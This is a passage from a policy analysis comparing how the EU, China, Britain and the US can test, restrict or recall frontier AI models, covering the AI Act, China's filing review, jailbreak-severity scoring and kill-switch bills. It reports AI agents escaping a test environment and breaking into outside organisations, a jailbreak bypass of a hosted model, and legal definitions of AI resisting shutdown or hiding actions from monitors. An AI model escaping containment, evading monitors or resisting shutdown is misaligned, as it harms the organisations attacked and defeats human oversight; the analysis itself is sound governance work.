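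Britain got its access back through private lobbying, and press accounts of the reversal mention no written terms. The White House could therefore make the same request again if a new model worries it or if the two governments clash over something else. They already disagree about regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common safety standards, while Trump prefers to let companies regulate themselves.

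A British law could require testing before a developer sells a model in Britain. The changes Narayan was preparing in October would not do this, since they concern how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Even with a testing law, if the United States used export controls to keep a model from British testers, the developer could not obey both governments and would probably stop offering the model in Britain.

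An agreement between the two governments would deal with the problem more directly. It could give American testers a fixed head start and guarantee Britain a minimum testing period before launch. The developers would still have to consent, but they would no longer have to guess whether cooperating with one government would anger the other.

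## Where the law gives regulators power over a model: the European Union and China

Britain's institute depends on developers' consent, whereas the European Union and China have published rules that developers must follow. Under EU law, a company can release a model without prior approval, and regulators can investigate. Chinese law requires many companies to pass a government review before the public can use their service, but the review mostly concerns whether the model's answers are politically and socially acceptable.

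### Which models the AI Act covers most strictly

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. It places its strictest duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the European Commission's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact.

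The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 reporting rule, so the presumption applies to many models besides the few at the frontier.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Training takes so much planning that a company can know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before customers do. The developer can argue that its model should not have the label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold, so the threshold mainly determines which side has to argue first.

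Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models from theft. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough.

A voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has promised to trust signatories more, and other companies can expect more questions (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

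Developers who follow the code send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on sale. But nobody has to approve the report, and neither the code nor the Act imposes a waiting period. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, EU law already required the company to have assessed the model's risks, but not to get permission to release it.

### What the Commission can demand

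The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that it postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendment did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models.

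The official wording of the main powers is in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information by a deadline | Requests from 24 August |
| 92 | Test a model, if necessary with outside experts, and get access to it, including its source code | None |
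| 93 | Require safety measures, or require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| 101 | Fine the company | None |

Draft procedural rules would also let officials inspect a model's weights and the computers that host it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. The limit is the same whether a company breaks its safety duties, withholds documents, refuses access to a model or ignores a demand to withdraw one, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so a company cannot reduce its maximum fine by refusing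 to cooperate.

Article 93 gives the Commission considerable discretion. Before the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and have a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, withdrawing the model requires neither, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", as all measures under the article must be. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

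The Commission can also talk to the company first and turn its promises into binding commitments. If Anthropic had made its June promises to the Commission instead of to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Commission could have fined the company if it broke them.

A company facing the withdrawal of its model in the EU has rights that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission must state its reasons and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, although it can skip this step in an emergency. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. An order like Lutnick's, which gave no evidence and took effect the same evening, would be hard to defend under these rules.

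### Mythos, Fable and the first formal requests

The Commission could not yet enforce any of this when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said developers would have to comply with requests for information and access to models from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

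In the meantime, the EU had to negotiate. By 1 June, Anthropic had decided to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. But ENISA was not reported to be testing a model until September, and by then the model was Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the talks took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

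The American export order may explain part of the delay, because it cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 in June and left the US government with influence over who regained access. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and its access depended on Anthropic's consent rather than on Article 92.

Lutnick's order cut off Europeans' access to Fable 5, and Anthropic restored it a month before the Commission's new powers began, so the episode did not test those powers either. The Commission is not publicly known to have taken any formal action that names Mythos Preview or Fable 5.

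The AI Office took its first formal action on 24 August, after the summer's break-ins during testing, by sending its first "simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

Virkkunen described those questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She said it had not asked every developer, because it was already in close contact with some. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering.

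In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech that the office had sent requests but did not name the recipients.

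On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Five days later, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took a friendlier approach, saying the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace the development of frontier models (Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

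The AI Office's stated policy is to use technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" and to keep its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

### Whether the Act covers accidents in testing

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI's agent escaped from a testing environment, so the exemption is a natural defence.

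The best reply is that the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in "real world conditions", and a model that breaks into a real company is operating in the real world. But legislators had planned trials in mind when they wrote that phrase, so it fits an accidental connection to the internet awkwardly. The exemption would also give little protection to a company that had already released the model it was testing.

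On 9 October Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The same day, the Commission's panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, held a special meeting about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. If Virkkunen is wrong about the law, the Commission can do little about the stage at which the summer's failures happened.

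Even if she is right, the AI Office has few people to carry out investigations. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission had asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the Commission also plans for Europe to be able to test models by 2027. Until then, a serious evaluation of a frontier model would probably depend heavily on outside experts, who are scarce.

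### Italy's faster route

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has acted against AI services much faster than the AI Office has. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after explaining its use of data more clearly, giving people a way to object, and asking users to confirm their age.

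In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after announcing its questions, the Garante rejected this reply and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

These orders show how quickly a European regulator can interrupt a hosted service, but they were about personal data. The Garante could not have used the same law against a model just because it was good at hacking. The DeepSeek order did not affect the company's published weights, which Italian businesses could still use without sending data to China.

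### China's review before launch

China has regulated generative AI services under its Interim Measures since 15 August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and a filing before opening it to the public in mainland China. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

The company that offers the service submits documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which checks them and passes them to the national office. These include the company's own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A company that builds its product on somebody else's approved model can usually go through a simpler local registration instead.

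A national standard, in force since November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It grew out of a technical document of February 2024 and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is about violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and promoting terrorism. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company prepares three sets of questions and tests the model on a sample from each:

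| Type of question | Minimum in the set | Minimum tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third set includes harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The standard also requires reviewers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable.

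With a sample of 1,000 questions, a model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time would nearly always reach the 90% pass mark, and one at 88% would nearly always miss it. It is much harder to predict which answers officials will accept, because they also test the model themselves. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first review for reasons that "weren't very clear". It passed the second time, after months of guessing and adjusting.

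The Interim Measures set no deadline for this review, which commonly takes several months but can go faster when the government wants it to. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, and by November 2025 more than 600 had.

A company cannot lawfully open its service until officials accept its filing, so filing works much like licensing. Regulators can also inspect the service later, demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, and suspend it.

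### What the Chinese review leaves out

The standard contains no test of whether a model can break into a computer network, help someone make a biological weapon or escape from a testing environment. A model as good at hacking as Mythos could pass if its answers to the test questions were acceptable. The February 2024 document did tell companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or be used to make malware or weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

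Chinese authorities are aware of the gap. An official safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, but does not set a level of ability at which a developer must withhold a model.

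The filing system also covers only services for the public in mainland China. A company can develop a model, use it internally or sell it abroad without filing under the Interim Measures. Because the measures regulate services, they are a poor fit for weights published for download, such as those of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

China has a list of technologies that can't be exported without permission. Since 2020 it has included some kinds of AI, such as the algorithms that recommend videos, which gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok's American business. The government could probably extend the list to the weights of leading models. But China's leading developers were still giving such weights away in the summer of 2026, so export law was not stopping them.

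OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so regulators there have never had to decide whether the public may use GPT-5.6 or Fable 5.

### Certainty, speed and scope

Both systems give companies more to plan around than the unpublished US framework does. A Chinese developer knows how many questions its model will be asked and what score it needs, but may not know why if the model fails. EU law sets out a developer's duties and the largest possible fine, but the developer has to judge for itself how much it must reduce a risk. Chinese companies have little reason to challenge an official's judgement, since they will need the same officials to accept their next filing. A company in the EU can challenge a decision in court and keep selling its other models in the meantime.

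Companies can put products on the EU market without waiting for permission, while China's review delays most new public services by months, including harmless ones. The EU is probably slower than China to take products off the market. In the first four months of enforcement, the Commission is known only to have asked questions. The EU's approach is easier to defend for a hosted model, because the developer can still change the model or switch it off after release.

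The AI Act's duties also cover open models with systemic risk, which the US framework exempts. But a recall would come too late once a model's weights were published, so the Commission would have to use the notice it gets under the two-week notification rule to examine the model and persuade the developer to delay release. China already has a procedure for checking services before launch, but to stop a dangerous open model it would need different tests and a rule that covers publishing weights.

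## How evidence of danger is weighed against other interests

A government has to decide how dangerous a model must be to justify the downsides of restricting it. On 12 June 2026, US officials and Anthropic disagreed about this, partly because they measured danger differently. Officials looked at how capable the underlying model was, while Anthropic looked at what the bypass gave attackers that they could not get elsewhere.

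### Absolute risk and added risk

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the total risk "absolute" and the difference from a baseline "marginal". The baseline might be a world without AI, the models of a past year or those on sale today.

Suppose a gang wants to break into a hospital's network. One regulator blocks any model that would give the gang more than a 5% chance of success. Another blocks any model that would add more than two percentage points to the chance the gang already has. These invented figures show that either regulator can be the stricter one:

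| Situation | Chance with existing tools | Chance with the new model | Absolute limit (5%) | Added limit (2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models already on sale | 10% | 11% | Block | Allow |
| No strong models on sale | 1% | 4% | Allow | Block |

The added-risk rule becomes more permissive as other models improve. If cheap models give the gang a 5% chance, a new model that gives it 11% adds six points, and the second regulator blocks it. If cheap models reach 10% a year later, the same model adds one point and passes, although it still gives the gang an 11% chance.

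Small increases in risk also accumulate. If the gang's chance starts at 1% and each new model adds two percentage points, every release passes the second test, and the chance reaches 11% after five releases. The absolute limit would have stopped the third release. *Marginal Risk Is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the problem grows with the number of developers, since ten companies that each add 1% a month together add 10% a month. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends setting a tolerable level of total risk before judging any model by what it adds.

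Absolute risk is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), governments and companies often use a model's abilities as a substitute. The secret hacking benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is an example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that such fixed thresholds can quickly become outdated, because what counts as an advanced hacking skill today may later be routine defensive practice.

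A government can use absolute risk to judge whether the situation is acceptable, and added risk to judge whether blocking a particular model would help. If the absolute risk is too high but the new model adds almost nothing to it, blocking that model would achieve little, and the government needs to deal with all the comparable models or strengthen society's defences.

### How companies use the comparison

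Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, refer to competitors' models in their safety policies. OpenAI's policy, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's original, stricter policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, whatever its competitors did, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic changed this in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic kept a fixed baseline for at least one danger. To judge whether a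 model could replace the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, the policy suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge their rivals' abilities and safeguards accurately. They also say that when a company lowers its own safeguards, the risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both.

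The first two conditions seem to have held in June, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were well known and on sale. The third is less certain, but Amazon's researchers are not known to have got anything from Fable 5 that would have been more useful when combined with another model.

### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

After Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates the severity of hacking jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

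An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is how many kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

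The capability gain matters most, because if it is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors cannot lower this level, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

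Log4Shell is a reassuring example because the baseline rose when defenders learned about the flaw. But the baseline also rises when a careless company releases a dangerous model. An attacker then gains less from the next jailbreak, as with Log4Shell, even though everyone is less safe than before. Both cases get the same score on the scale, so a government would need to track total danger separately.

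### Scoring the June bypass

Applied to the bypass that Amazon reported, the scale gives one fairly well-supported score and three guesses:

| Measure | Likely score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration |
| Breadth | Low, a guess | It revealed several flaws, but only one demonstration of an attack is known |
| Ease of weaponisation | Medium or high, a guess | The prompts reportedly resembled ordinary defensive questions |
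| Discoverability | Anywhere from zero to full marks | Amazon found it within days but kept the details confidential |

The last row shows that the draft can give the same technique conflicting scores for discoverability. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it secret and full marks if it is very easy to find. The June bypass may have fitted both descriptions if, as officials said, several other companies had also found a workaround.

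A capability gain of zero gives a result of CJS-0, whatever the other three scores are. Zero is a reasonable score for what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it is less certain for the technique itself, because no one has published a test of it on harder targets. If such a test had shown even a small gain, the other three scores would have counted, and two of them might have been high.

An obvious objection is that Anthropic would have been scoring its own product. It chose the comparison models, ran the tests and stood to regain a valuable product if the bypass looked harmless. Drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google helps a little, since they might object to a score that favored Anthropic unfairly. But all four companies sell access to AI models and would benefit from a lenient scale.

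CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that the government score jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on models from across the industry. The paper's four measures are similar to Anthropic's but include depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. This is a useful addition, because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less helpful to someone attacking a company network.

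CNAS also proposes matching the response to the severity of the problem. Officials could ask for a repair, stronger safeguards generally or checks on users' identities before they cut off public access. In June the government went almost directly to cutting off access. The severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute when CNAS published its proposal two weeks later.

### Revenue and disrupted customers

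Restricting a model costs its developer money and can disrupt customers who depend on it. Tighter security for research inside OpenAI also caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that fixed safety standards could hold back development, depending on what other developers do.

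The best-known argument for accepting such costs is an essay Dario Amodei published two days before the order. He compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued that the government should block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An airline's lost ticket sales don't justify letting it fly an unsafe aircraft, especially when a crash could harm people on the ground.

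The comparison with aircraft regulation works well for deciding who should bear the cost, but less well for weighing the evidence. Aircraft regulators have agreed tests and long accident records, while Anthropic itself says the AI industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

Whether the shutdown was worthwhile depends on how much risk the model added, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, for illustration, that the shutdown cost Anthropic and its customers $50 million a day, or $900 million over 18 days, and that a serious attack would have cost the public $10 billion. The shutdown would have been worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of such an attack by at least nine percentage points. The reduction was probably close to zero if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, but a nine-point reduction would be more plausible if the bypass gave them the full abilities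 of Mythos.

### Defenders' need for access

Defenders lost one of their best tools in June. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report, said that if national defence was the goal, the government had "scored an own goal". Anthropic says the security community has long believed that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders overall, a view the US government has shared.

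But Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argued in its *Rapid Reaction* that the government cannot simply provide early access and hope that organisations patch faster. Project Glasswing, for example, overloaded open-source maintainers.

Stifel's point supports paying for repairs as well as access, but gives little reason to withdraw a tool from organisations that use it well. The defenders' argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations had, than for Fable 5, which attackers could also subscribe to. The June order at first treated the two models alike, even though access was easiest to justify for Mythos 5 users.

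### China and open models

The main argument against delay is the race with China, which David Sacks reportedly raised with President Trump in May. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes him as calling "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation. The White House used similar language at the start of Executive Order 14409, where it refuses to "stifle this innovation".

The strength of this argument depends on how long the restriction lasts. CAISI estimated that China's best open model was eight months behind in general ability, and UK AISI estimated that open models were four to five months behind on hacking tasks. A 30-day review uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, or less if the developer keeps training its next model during it. An indefinite ban would be much harder to justify, because open models could reach the same level while it was still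 in force.

The lag is also a reason for a short delay, since defenders can use it to make repairs before criminals can download a similar model.

The choice of baseline matters especially for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the scrutiny of an open release on how it compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most testing, and one well below them would need only light checks. This would reduce the burden on small developers. But the closed frontier moves quickly, so an open model well below it in 2027 could be better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026, and still get only light checks.

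The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) are stricter, warning that judging each open model against earlier ones is a "slippery slope". Open models need a fixed limit more than hosted ones do, because nobody can take back published weights. The US review framework instead exempts open models.

### The government's own use

The government may also want to use a model itself. When Trump signed the executive order, the White House said early access would help secure critical infrastructure and "strengthen the government's own cyber defenses", according to 560 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. This is the strongest argument for giving officials a model before the public gets it, since a hostile country could exploit flaws in federal systems.

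The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that if officials could veto releases, they could use their control over a company's revenue to demand concessions unrelated to safety. The institute points to China, where registration began as a light requirement after launch and became a form of licensing. Stout, a scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics, approves of the executive order overall but fears that even the order's voluntary review could give future administrations too much leverage, according to the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*.

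A government's wish to use a model does not affect how dangerous the model is to others. The White House mixed its own interest with the question of danger in April, when it opposed wider access to Mythos partly to protect its own service. Other governments want these models for the same reasons. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the June order cut allied governments off from a model important to their security, while Washington insisted that no supplier should be able to do this to the United States.

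Officials could reduce the conflict by having one group judge a model's danger and another arrange the government's access to it. The NSA currently does some of both, because it decides which models count as covered and also uses them.

### A legal power to block releases

Supporters of a legal power to block releases want Congress to settle who can use it and on what evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, calls for a mandatory review of the most powerful models in *FLI President on White House Executive Order* (2026), with power to block any that pose an "unacceptable national security risk". Under such a law, officials would have had to decide whether to block Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June. They would have needed a definition of "unacceptable", and a separate power to recall the model over a jailbreak found afterwards.

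Anthropic's more detailed *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator would check their work and publish a review.

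A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic proposes several optional protections against misuse of this power. One would require the agency to go to court, with temporary measures available in an emergency. Another would bar it from acting on its own judgement of the risk.

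On 12 June, Amazon's report alone would not have been enough under the framework. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and would have failed the independence test, so a qualified evaluator would have had to confirm the danger. Under the court option, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would also have had to present his evidence to a judge, who could have allowed a temporary restriction if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

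That would have prevented an unexplained order, but it could be too slow if a jailbreak were dangerous and the evaluator had not yet examined it. A better version might let government testers trigger a restriction lasting a few days while an outside evaluator repeated their tests.

*What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes Sacks accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it uses fear to shape rules in its own favor. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that it can afford to follow and rivals may struggle to meet. But the framework's thresholds exempt small startups, and its main burdens would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

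According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's proposal of the same month does not go as far, because the evaluator it proposes could not block a release. On 12 June, such an evaluator could have advised officials but could not have stopped Anthropic.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after a "covered incident".

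The House text of the U.S. *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines such incidents narrowly. They include an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing goals that its developer and operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count.

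An order would have to be proportionate, and the secretary would have to explain it to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill would have given officials no power over Fable 5 on 12 June. Amazon's researchers were testing the model, and nobody had reported any damage. Even if a criminal had used the bypass, officials might still have had to wait for deaths or very large losses before acting. The bill suits a model that is out of control much better than one that people might misuse.

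The bill may not cover its own leading example either. Lawmakers cited the break-in at Hugging Face as support for the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). But OpenAI's models broke in during testing, and the bill exempts some testing. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left, but its exemption for "other structured testing" has no such limit, so the break-in could be exempt. Congress could fix this by exempting only tests that stay contained.

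### Published criteria and outside assessors

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes changes to the executive order instead of a new power to block models. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, assess models. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, though they depend on the government. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what the organisations do.

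These changes would not have bound Lutnick, because his order rested on export law. If he had followed the same principles on 12 June, he would have asked one of these centres to reproduce Amazon's result before acting. Published criteria would also have helped him decide who could keep Mythos 5. The government took two weeks to approve its first list of organisations.

The Cato Institute (2026) argues that even if Congress created a vetting system, officials should publish their reasons for restricting a model and let companies and scientists challenge them. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to explain the danger publicly on 12 June, perhaps leaving out the prompts that produced it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that reports of test results also state the tests' limits, since no safe test can fully reproduce a real crisis. For Fable 5, that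 would have meant admitting that the known results came from easy targets.

### The case against such powers

The R Street Institute opposes the government's June export-control order and warns against making such orders a habit. It argues that once officials have used export controls this way, any later administration can use them against any company it finds inconvenient. Critics quoted in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* call the order a "prior restraint on expression", meaning that the government stopped speech in advance because of a speculative danger.

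R Street also doubts that the controls could work. Inspectors can check that a shipped machine is where it should be, but a foreign user of a hosted model can disguise their location, and an American can forward the model's answers abroad. This is a good argument against controls based on nationality, but a weaker one against a complete shutdown, which does stop people from using a hosted model.

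By R Street's standards, officials on 12 June would have needed to publish criteria and apply them equally to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They would probably have issued no order, which would have been better given how little Amazon's researchers obtained. But R Street does not explain what officials should do if a developer refuses to fix a jailbreak that does give criminals something new.
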